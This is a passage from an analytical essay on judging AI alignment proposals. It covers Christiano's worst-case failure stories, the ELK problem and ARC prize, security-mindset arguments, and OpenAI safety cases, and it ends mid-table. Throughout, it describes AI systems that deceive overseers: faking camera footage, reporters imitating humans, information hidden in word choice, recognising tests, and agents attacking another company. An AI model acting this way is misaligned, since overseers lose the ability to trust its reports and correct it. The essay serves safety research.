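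Most ideas for avoiding deception depend on what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow, and much of that is unknown. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. He admits that this stricter standard may be impossible to meet, but he argues that work towards it can go faster. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, and these failure stories can use simple, extreme cases.

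The first version of a failure story is usually vague, so he adds detail. If the system in the story deceives people, he works out how it does so and why training would have produced such a system. If the details contradict each other or something he knows about the world, he drops the story. If the story holds together, he repairs the method or looks for a new one. When he runs out of methods, he goes back to the stories and looks for an assumption about the world that would exclude them, which he then has to state openly. He also tries to merge stories about particular methods into one about a whole class, or even into an account of why alignment cannot be done. He would count such an account as a kind of success because it would show where the difficulty lies.

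If he cannot think of a story in which a method fails, he specifies the method more precisely, because flaws are easier to find in a precise method. If he still cannot think of one, the method is ready for someone to build and test.

### Two stories in detail

Christiano's failure story for training on human ratings is that the system comes to understand its plans better than its raters do and fakes what they see. An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for copies of an AI system to answer. Developers train a new system to match the combined answer, then repeat the process with the new system as the assistant. Debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, relies on a similar hope that people can judge something too hard to evaluate directly by checking small pieces of it.

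Christiano attacks this whole family with a story about knowledge that cannot be broken into pieces. A system learns from a vast amount of video, and gradient descent searches through many possible models of the physical world until it finds a good one. The model predicts what cameras will show, and also things that no camera shows, such as what code a nearby computer is running. These predictions are worth money and have no close substitute. But an assistant that has to justify the model cannot repeat the search, because it took far more computation than the finished system can do when it answers a question, and cannot consult a full record of it, because the intermediate results were too numerous to store.

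If the people in charge refuse to use a model they cannot check, they lose to competitors who use it. If they use it, the system might choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show everyone pleasant but false footage. The assistants could not warn them, because they cannot access the model's predictions about those computers.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, recalled an older version of this objection, in which the system must translate between two languages but the people overseeing it know only one. He asked why Christiano had taken so long to move on to a different algorithm. Christiano replied that he had probably always had some story of how amplification might fail, but that until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes. He added that it was still not "super obvious" that the approach could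 not work, and that he did not think anyone had written very clean arguments against it. Under the worst-case standard, even this modest basis is enough to reject a major proposal.

His next candidate was imitative generalisation, in which developers search only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. They look for a model that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video.

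In the failure story for this proposal, a model that describes the world atom by atom makes the best predictions. Suppose the search favours simple models as AIXI does, halving a model's starting weight for each extra bit. A person using the atomic model could calculate every pixel of the video, but might want to know whether there is a burglar in the room. To answer that, they would need the model to include a glossary of which arrangements of atoms count as a burglar. A glossary of 10,000 bits would divide the model's weight by 2 to the power of 10,000 without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out, and the person would have no way to tell what was happening in the room.

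On closer inspection, Christiano found that this story was inconsistent. No computer can run a detailed simulation of the physics of a world that contains it, so the system would have to describe parts of the world in rougher, higher-level terms. But those terms could still be lower-level than human concepts, or simply alien, and the glossary would still be missing. He concluded that this weaker version of the story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

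So adding detail does expose mistakes, and a story's author can turn out to be wrong. But this story didn't depend on the atoms. It required only a mismatch between the terms that predict well and the terms people care about. A proposer who finds an error in a failure story should check whether the story depends on the part that was wrong.

### What a rejection asserts

Christiano concluded that training on human feedback "can't handle the worst plausible situation". He thought the failure in his story was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time to appear. He would have rejected the method even if he had thought the failure improbable, as long as he could find no contradiction in the story.

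A failure story challenges the claim that the method works however the unknown facts about learning turn out. It counts against this claim much as one missed security hole counts against the claim that a reviewer always blocks them. The story is weaker evidence, though, because the hole is real, while the story is only consistent with what its author knows, and the atomic story also seemed consistent for a while. A failure story alone does not refute weaker claims, such as that a method usually works or that it works up to human level.

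Christiano's forecasts are much more hopeful than his rejections of proposals might suggest. In the comments on his post, he attributed much of his optimism to the chance that "winging it" would work until early AI systems changed the situation. In 2026 he guessed that existing methods for alignment and control had a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. That is a large risk if it could mean losing control of such systems, and a good reason to look for more robust methods, but it is far from expecting every method he has rejected to fail.

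Passing the standard would also prove little. Christiano put the chance of finding a method for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments might still reveal a problem that nobody had imagined. He expected the practical work that followed to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

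Another commenter on the post placed the standard on a scale of five, according to what it takes to be satisfied with a method:

1. *Naive*: someone can tell a story about how the method works.
2. *Typical-case*: people have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. *Worst-case*: people have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
4. *Ordinary paranoia*: people have tried hard and cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
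5. *Security mindset*: in addition, someone has written out an argument that the method will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Christiano accepted the worst-case label but saw no sharp line between it and ordinary paranoia. The failures he looked for could become less and less plausible until they were obviously absurd. He regarded the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. After searching long enough without finding a story in which a method fails, researchers can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. He expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as work moved in that direction.

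The commenter expected the better AI companies, those with large and respected safety teams, to use the typical-case standard. Such a company and a critic with one coherent failure story may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether to go ahead, because they demand different levels of safety.

### Objections to the standard

Nobody has defined "plausible". Christiano concedes that this makes the problem incredibly imprecise, but points out that cryptography began similarly. Early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He also compares his stories to the hard cases that computer scientists use when they design algorithms. A theorist may start with a vague idea of a graph, say two dense clusters with only two links between them, and rarely needs to specify the rest. The theorist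 could always specify the graph completely, whereas nobody can do that for a story about the world, but Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree. In practice he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't, which he calls a pretty low bar.

With a bar that low, one story might defeat every method. Shah constructed one in which the designers overlook a situation, and the system learns a rule that works in every situation they considered but fails in the one they missed. Christiano answered that he often starts with a story like this, but then has to say what rule the system learned and why it leads to catastrophe. He adds a limited amount of detail and, if he finds no contradiction, accepts the story as plausible enough. Shah did not think he could apply this procedure himself, because it relied so much on Christiano's judgement about when to stop. This seems to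 me a more serious problem than the missing definition, since two careful critics could reach opposite verdicts on the same method and have no agreed way to settle it.

Another complaint is that the imagined systems are unrealistically simple. A real network will not simulate physics atom by atom or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on messier reasoning. He does exclude stories in which the system is too weak to use language or to understand roughly what people want, but this does not exclude stories about very capable systems whose reasoning is simple.

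Many readers thought Christiano had set himself an impossible task, because any method must fail under some conditions. He called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He was hopeful partly because, in his experience, people surprisingly often either solve theoretical problems or learn why they can't. He also had an intuition about software. If opening a malicious file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes, somebody wrote the program badly, and good code should prevent this whatever the facts about file compression. He felt the same about an AI system that schemes against its makers. One commenter replied that such scheming is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write the code that would avoid it. Both can be true, but the intuition doesn't provide a method for preventing scheming, and the best way to test it was to invite many people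 to look for one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, publicly applied the standard to one problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and the system carries out actions whose forecasts look good. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so it contains that information. The problem, ELK for short, is to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions truthfully.

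A natural first attempt, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure what happened, does not guarantee honest answers in hard cases, because two very different reporters would give the same answers in the easy ones. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. They get identical scores in training, so the scores are no reason to expect the direct translator. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

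Christiano and colleagues framed the search for a better training strategy as a game. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the situation is inconsistent. In most of the breaker's situations, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Real networks are messier, but a strategy must work in every situation that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely.

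The breaker's story counts as a counterexample only if the system understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and there are good grounds for thinking it has the information to know that. A story in which the system denies that the diamond is gone would qualify, but one in which it gives a debatable answer about a borderline case would not.

The builder next proposed having people operate the vault themselves and label the results, since they would know about tricks that an observer might miss. The breaker answered with a reporter that simulates the best inference a human could make, which would catch those tricks but miss any that depend on physics no human understands. The builder then gave people AI assistants to extend their knowledge. The breaker replied that gradient descent might produce some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example,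 predicting how a protein folds may take much less work than explaining why it folds that way.

That last reply is about how much computation the strategy needs. With enough computation, people might learn everything the predictor had learned, and the strategy would then work. Christiano and colleagues reject it because they want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than an unsafe system. Otherwise, they fear, someone will have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one. This requirement is sensible in a world of careless competitors, but it does not show that the strategy would mislead a laboratory or government willing to use the extra computation.

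The report is also open about its focus on systems beyond human level. It raises the concern that a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, too quickly for anyone to develop another. This is a reason to want a method that works beyond human level, but it leaves open that a more limited method could work for human-level AI.

### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for strategies that its existing counterexamples did not defeat. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if the breaker would need to specify something new to defeat it. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it offered a promising new idea or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also argue that some of the breaker's assumptions were impossible or inconsistent with each other. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the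 contest, later entries had to address it too.

The rules listed nine features of the imagined world, and an entry had to work with all of them present. Among other things, the mismatch between the predictor's terms and human terms could be arbitrarily severe, and translating between them could require arbitrarily large amounts of computation. After some kinds of tampering, no further action would reveal that anything was wrong. If each feature independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all nine being true would be about 1 in 500. They are probably not independent, since several might arrive together as systems grow, but the calculation shows how much a worst case can differ from a forecast.

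According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them $70,000 in total. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the maximum prize. ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families and published counterexamples to them, so most winning proposals overcame the counterexamples already listed but failed against a new one.

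Many entrants noticed that a direct translator's answers change when the diamond is stolen behind a hacked camera, while a human simulator's do not. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the video. Its answers vary a lot but are unrelated to the truth.

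Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system. A dishonest reporter could pass such a test by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this loophole was almost always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that the loophole defeated. Some entrants closed the loophole by restricting the form of the answers and checking them for consistency. ARC could defeat these proposals only by supposing that the reporter could hide information in details that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded the proposals prizes. The size of an award therefore depended partly on how much the breaker had to assume, and recording a proposal only as "rejected" would leave that out.

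One group of entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Their approach resembled a view that ARC found common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later change is small. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, one can forecast by following individual cells or the moving shapes they form. When a new way of forecasting first appears, adding a human simulator for it could be easier than learning to translate it. ARC did not claim that networks usually develop this way, so anyone who holds the common view about current systems can still test it on them.

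Some proposals, such as adding cameras or making them harder to tamper with, fell outside the problem as ARC had posed it. They would help in many real vaults, but ARC was interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. ARC was also unsure of some of its own counterexamples, and said that one against compressing the predictor's state might not be computationally feasible. In the comments, an entrant insisted that ARC's counterexample did not apply to his proposal, and an organiser admitted having misremembered the proposal and asked for a more precise description.

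*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) described the setting as a "contrived hypothetical situation". A commenter on the results argued that data alone are generally consistent with many possible models, so a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, and requiring it to work for every possible model excludes such solutions from the start. Mark Xu of ARC still saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case. He did not want to relax the worst-case requirement until a counterexample showed a fundamental reason why it could not be met.

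### What became of the programme

ARC did not find that reason, or a strategy that survived, during the contest. It moved on to the more basic problem of how to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. ARC described *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on one part of this problem, as central to its approach to ELK. According to *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, such explanations could help identify when a new input may lead to abnormal behaviour. In the vault example, an explanation of why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond would include the diamond. If a new forecast came about in a different way, that would be a warning of tampering, even if nobody could identify the tampering.

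*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of the field, still lists the worst case as the target. It gives the current goal as predicting a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs would. Sampling is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a system does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such an input. An explanation of how the network works might reveal the danger before it occurs. ARC reported unusually fast theoretical progress in 2025, including fairly general methods for some mathematical problems of this kind, though these problems are still far simpler than those posed by a modern language model.

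A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left very sceptical and published a series of criticisms. One is, in effect, a failure story about ARC's own method. Some of what a language model does has no explanation beyond its data. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appear in that order in the text. Anyone explaining the model has to take such facts as given. But if they may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, a deceptive model could pass, and the researcher saw no clear way to allow the first kind of assumption while ruling out the second.

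In 2026 Christiano, who returned that year to run ARC, replied that it had changed its approach. It now aims to explain everything inside the computation and to accept only facts about the outside data, preferring simple ones. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so he expects the method to avoid it. ARC has not yet shown this on a real network. Christiano also thought it more likely than not that explaining what a network has learned is much harder than training it. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach was going to fail, he thought ARC had a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

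## Security mindset and the presumption of failure

Some critics distrust a new proposal even before they have a failure story that shows where it breaks, because most new proposals turn out to be flawed and their designers are badly placed to notice. This attitude comes from computer security, where it has served people well, but it is much less clear how far it applies to AI.

### From ant farms to AI

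In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He and a friend had once opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card for the address to which the company would post them. The friend was surprised that a company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone he named. A student on a university course that tried to teach this way of thinking noticed that a car dealership had returned her car when she gave only her surname, so a thief who knew a customer's surname might have been able to take the car.

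Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly consider accidental failures, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals also have to consider deliberate ones.

Yudkowsky put numbers on this difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. Coral, a security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2400 possible inputs. A billion random inputs a second would not include a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one.

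Coral calls it ordinary paranoia when a programmer imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. For example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. The programmer could go further and hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who has found a way to read two of those places can probably read all seven. Someone with the security mindset would store only a hash of each password, so that an attacker who steals the file still cannot use it to log in. A hash is a scrambled version of the password that the computer can compare with a scrambled login attempt but cannot practically unscramble.

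Someone with ordinary paranoia produces a list of blocked attacks, while someone with the security mindset looks for a short argument, from few assumptions, that no attack will work. The argument for the hashed system no longer needs the assumption that nobody can read the disk. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case the hash has a flaw. She also grants that an argument with two true assumptions is better than an argument with one false assumption.

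Yudkowsky applied this to AI with an example from a conversation about how to stop a system from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on anyone's guess about the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. The argument for safety then depends on the measurement working, but not on any assumption about speed.

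### Reasons to presume failure

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* makes the attitude a rule for alignment research, under which researchers should treat every idea, including their own next one, as flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

One reason for this rule is that designers are poor judges of their own work. As Schneier put it, anyone can design a cipher that he cannot break. Philip Zimmermann, who later invented the encryption program PGP, designed a cipher at college in the early 1970s and believed that no intelligence agency could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

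Arbital's example from AI is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI motivated to find better ways to compress its sensory data would do science and create art. Arbital objects that the AI would do better to build devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. An encrypted string looks random, so the AI cannot compress it at first, but once it has the key it can compress the string to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for such an option. That may be right, and such reluctance among designers explains why other people should check their proposals, but the objection rests on the encrypted zeros and would be just as strong if he had looked for months.

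Arbital also compares building a bridge, which requires finding a design that stands, with designing a cipher, which requires finding a design that withstands every attack an opponent could find. Having to withstand every attack makes a good design harder to find and to recognise, since a thousand failed attacks do not rule out a successful one. But it also makes it easier to show that a bad design fails, because one successful attack is enough. A critic who has not found such an attack may reasonably doubt the design but has not shown that it fails.

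A bridge has to survive every storm, but engineers can put an upper limit on the wind, and storms don't target the weakest bolt as an attacker would. The conditions in an alignment proposal can also limit the attacks it has to withstand. If a company uses a second model to review code changes, for example, limiting changes to 500 lines leaves fewer attacks to consider, though still far too many to test one by one.

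Security professionals also worry about flaws that look harmless. The computer scientist Ed Felten discussed this habit in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that did not want replies to their emails had been sending them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, presumably thinking any replies would be harmless. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive them, including returned emails that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but routinely avoiding failures that seem harmless would have prevented the problem without that foresight.

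Arbital also argues that exotic failures matter because they show that the underlying design is wrong. If a space probe's software would crash whenever seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it even if they didn't expect that to happen during the mission. This reasoning suits software that people write line by line, because an unexpected crash shows that they misunderstood their own code. It is harder to apply to a trained neural network, whose developers never understood it that well. Practically every such network fails on some strange input, so a rule against designs with exotic flaws would exclude practically all of them. Some critics would accept that conclusion, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one training method to another. An exotic failure under a proposal's stated conditions still refutes a claim that the proposal always works, but not a claim that it usually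 works.

The last argument infers by induction that the next proposal will probably fail, because most earlier ones failed to solve the whole alignment problem. Suppose twenty proposals have failed and none has succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next proposal a 1 in 22 chance of success, or about 4.5 per cent. Passing review can raise that estimate. If a sound proposal always passes, and each independent review catches a flawed one half the time, a proposal that survives five reviews has about a 60 per cent chance of being sound. But if the reviewers share the same blind spots, the five reviews count as only one, and the chance is about 9 per cent.

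The record is also less clear than it is for ciphers. When someone breaks a cipher, nobody can deny it, because the attacker can read the messages. Many alignment proposals count as failures because critics found an argument against them persuasive, and anyone who rejects the argument will count fewer failures. The proposals also failed as complete solutions, usually for systems smarter than people, so their failure is little evidence against a modest proposal to have one model check code written by another model that programs no better than a skilled human.

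These arguments make "unsupported" a sensible default verdict on a proposal that nobody has tried to break. To call it "false as stated", a critic still needs something specific, such as a successful attack, a proof or a measured failure rate. The default has exceptions. A commenter on Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* pointed out that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best anyone can hope to say about a cipher, but that researchers can say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. For example, cryptographers can often prove that a protocol is secure as long as the cipher inside it is. A proposal that comes with a similar argument has some support before anyone attacks it.

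### Whether machine learning has an adversary

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, objected in 2023 that lessons from computer security do not carry over to machine learning. He thought machine learning was too strange for intuitions from any other field to be reliable. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model makes it only slightly worse, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually makes it produce nonsense or, worse, creates a security hole. Developers can often improve a model by doubling its size and changing little else, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice as large would explode.

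These facts are about changes nobody chose in order to cause harm. Coral's program also copes with random inputs for longer than the universe will last. To show that networks are safe from the failures that worry Yudkowsky, Pope needed a reason to think nothing would search for the harmful changes.

Pope's main argument is that alignment methods do not decay the way security products do. A security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. If an alignment method produces a system with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. Users do attack deployed models with prompts that trick them into misbehaving, but Pope noted that these attacks come from the users and not from the model. A badly misaligned system would be an adversary once it existed, but the possibility of such a system does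 not interfere with today's research.

Pope and Yudkowsky agree more here than it may seem. Pope wanted methods that avoid creating hostile systems, and Arbital likewise says the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard such an AI is to build.

The standard reply to Pope is already in the 2017 dialogue, where Coral says that optimisation matters more than the adversary. Suppose a company uses an automatic judge to score plans. One in a million possible plans is harmful, and a flaw in the judge makes it score these plans above every good one. If an AI system generates 100 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, it has about a 0.01 per cent chance of picking a harmful plan. With a million plans the chance is about 63 per cent, and with ten million a harmful choice is nearly certain. A strong enough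 search therefore finds the flaw as surely as an attacker would, even though nothing in the system is hostile.

I think that is a good answer to the claim that there is no danger without an adversary. It also limits what the security mindset can establish, because a flaw that ruins a search through ten million plans barely affects a search through a hundred. The criticism therefore applies only to systems that search hard enough, and a critic has to argue that the target system does.

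Whether training itself produces a hostile system is a separate question. One commenter on Arbital's page accepted the advice to assume that a system built to maximise something might do so very well, but thought it "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might create a malicious superintelligence. The commenter said the page had not defended that stronger claim. The reply was that evolution had done something similar, since it selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and people ended up wanting other things. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution shaped the brain's way of learning, which then produced people's values from their experience, while gradient descent acts directly on what a network has learned. The analogy with computer security can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how training works.

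Pope's figure of 99 per cent refers to training runs, so one run in 100 would still produce a system with bad values. Pope expected developers to reduce this risk by training several systems and having them check one another. If two runs fail independently, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. If the same mistake in the training data causes both failures, they will happen together about once in 100 attempts. Hidden keys can also fail together, since an attacker who can read two can probably read seven.

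He also objected to how researchers decide that something is broken. In security, people can usually check whether an attack succeeded, whereas in alignment someone produces an argument or an experiment and people disagree about what it means. For example, researchers had wondered whether training could produce patterns that preserve themselves by exploiting flaws in the search. Someone devised an artificial case with 16 dimensions in which gradient descent did produce such a pattern. When someone else raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, still tiny by the standards of real networks, the results were very different and weakly suggested that larger networks would have less of a problem. People interpreted both results in different ways.

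A proposal is supposed to overcome the presumption of failure by surviving attacks, which is hard to establish when people cannot agree whether an attack succeeded. Arbital recommends making proposals as mathematical as possible, as Hutter did with AIXI, but nobody has managed this for most of the training methods that companies now use.

### Studying a method and relying on it

Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof arises because some people are deciding whether to study a method and others whether to rely on it. The same objection can settle one of these decisions but not the other.

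Suppose the company that wants a second model to review its code would save $5 million if the method works and lose $1 billion if it fails. At first its managers are 99.9 per cent confident that the method works, so the expected value of relying on it is 0.999 × $5 million − 0.001 × $1 billion, a gain of about $4 million. A critic then points out that the two models may share a blind spot, and the managers' confidence falls to 90 per cent. The expected value is now 0.9 × $5 million − 0.1 × $1 billion, a loss of $95.5 million.

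Suppose the company could spend $200,000 on a study that would reveal whether the method works, and use the method only if it does. At 90 per cent confidence, the study is worth 0.9 × $5 million − $200,000, or $4.3 million. If further objections cut the managers' confidence to 10 per cent, the study would still be worth $300,000. The company should rely on the method untested only if it is more than about 99.5 per cent confident, but it should pay for the study at any confidence above 4 per cent. The critic's objection is therefore enough to rule out switching the reviewer on, but it gives the company little reason to stop working on it.

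The example assumes that the study is conclusive, but it may not be if the system behaves well only when watched. It also assumes that the study is safe, which can no longer be taken for granted with the most capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to examine the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. The large run was still research, but to start it OpenAI would have had to rely on its ability to contain the model. A critic could therefore oppose that run while supporting the smaller ones.

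In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral likewise concedes that it is often sensible to fix bugs as they appear in software that handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot injure anyone. But Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its leader plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral thinks this is hopeless, because nobody can add security to a finished system. The builders would have to design every exposed part for security from the start, and she expects the project to take at least 50 per cent longer or two extra years, whichever is less. If alignment is like this, researchers who study a method without considering how it might fail under pressure may have to start again before anyone can rely on it.

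The reader who questioned Arbital's page about gradient descent had the opposite priorities. Research time is limited, so work on exotic flaws leaves less time for obvious ones, such as a method that would make AI systems 100 times as expensive. The reader preferred to look for workable methods first and become more cautious as they appeared, and guessed that this would also have suited early cryptography. Coral's warning about late changes is a reason to worry about this plan, but a researcher who rejects every method at the outset will have nothing to make secure.

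Either way, Arbital recommends that anyone who dismisses an objection because of some further fact should mark that fact as a premise the plan depends on. If the company replies that its two models do not share blind spots, it can reasonably continue its research, but it must establish that they don't before it relies on the reviewer.

### Safety cases

Some industries already place the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this practice to safety-critical industries, where developers write a safety case, an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why building or releasing a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

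A safety case need not be a proof, but it resembles the argument Coral wants because it requires developers to write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes an early attempt to argue that a model's misalignment posed little risk. Reviewers disputed some details but agreed that the case had shown the risk to be very low. So developers can sometimes meet the burden, at least for one model at a time.

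In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover a model's internal use or public release.

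The procedure builds in much of the presumption of failure. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the training team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

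Under these rules, a leader may veto a run simply because its safety case is weak. The verdict is then "unsupported", which doesn't refute the training method, and the team can return with better evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be far ahead of existing practice.

By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relied heavily on isolating and monitoring models. It described this as several layers of protection, each of which might stop a failure that another had missed.

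Coral would probably dislike this approach. She favours extra layers as a fallback, but wants one main defence that should hold by itself. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a single weakness defeats all of them once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, however many layers the company adds. OpenAI looks for such weaknesses by having its strongest models try to escape. This test is demanding, but it only provides evidence about attacks those models can find, and a later model may find others. However, nobody has the short argument Coral wants for a modern language model, so the practical alternative to layers is to stop training such models, which some critics would choose.

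OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check parts of its argument. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will test specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Both claims are definite enough to refute. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi complains that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

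Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the burden to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments might play.

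## When an argument about an ideal optimiser applies to a weaker system

Any rule that requires new safeguards at a capability limit, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, depends on some idea of which failures become possible at which level of ability. Many of the best-known objections to alignment proposals don't include one. They describe what an ideal optimiser would do, and readers have to work out how much of the argument still applies to a system that is only about as clever as a good programmer.

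Arbital's *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty* says that anyone who predicts that an AI will behave dangerously should name the kind of advancement that produces the danger. For example, "An AI will resist being switched off" would become something like "an AI that has long-range goals, understands its off switch and can reach it will resist being switched off". A proposer can check each part of the longer claim against the target system, which is hard to do with the short one.

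### Six abilities that old objections depend on

An ideal optimiser has no limits on its ability to plan, so arguments about it rarely need to distinguish one ability from another, but real systems acquire abilities separately. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate relentless pursuit of a goal. Stockfish adapts its plan to every obstacle on the board, but it has no model of its programmers, so nobody worries that it will deceive them. Most of the objections in the table come from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster.

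| Ability | An old objection that depends on it | How far current systems have it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exhaustive search over plans | People cannot vet a system's plans, because it considers options that they never would (*AGI Ruin*) | Only in narrow domains such as chess. In open-ended work, METR's November 2026 figure has leading systems finishing week-long tasks about half the time |
| Knowledge of being overseen | Watching behaviour is no guide to a system that chooses what its overseers see (*AGI Ruin*) | Partly. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it |
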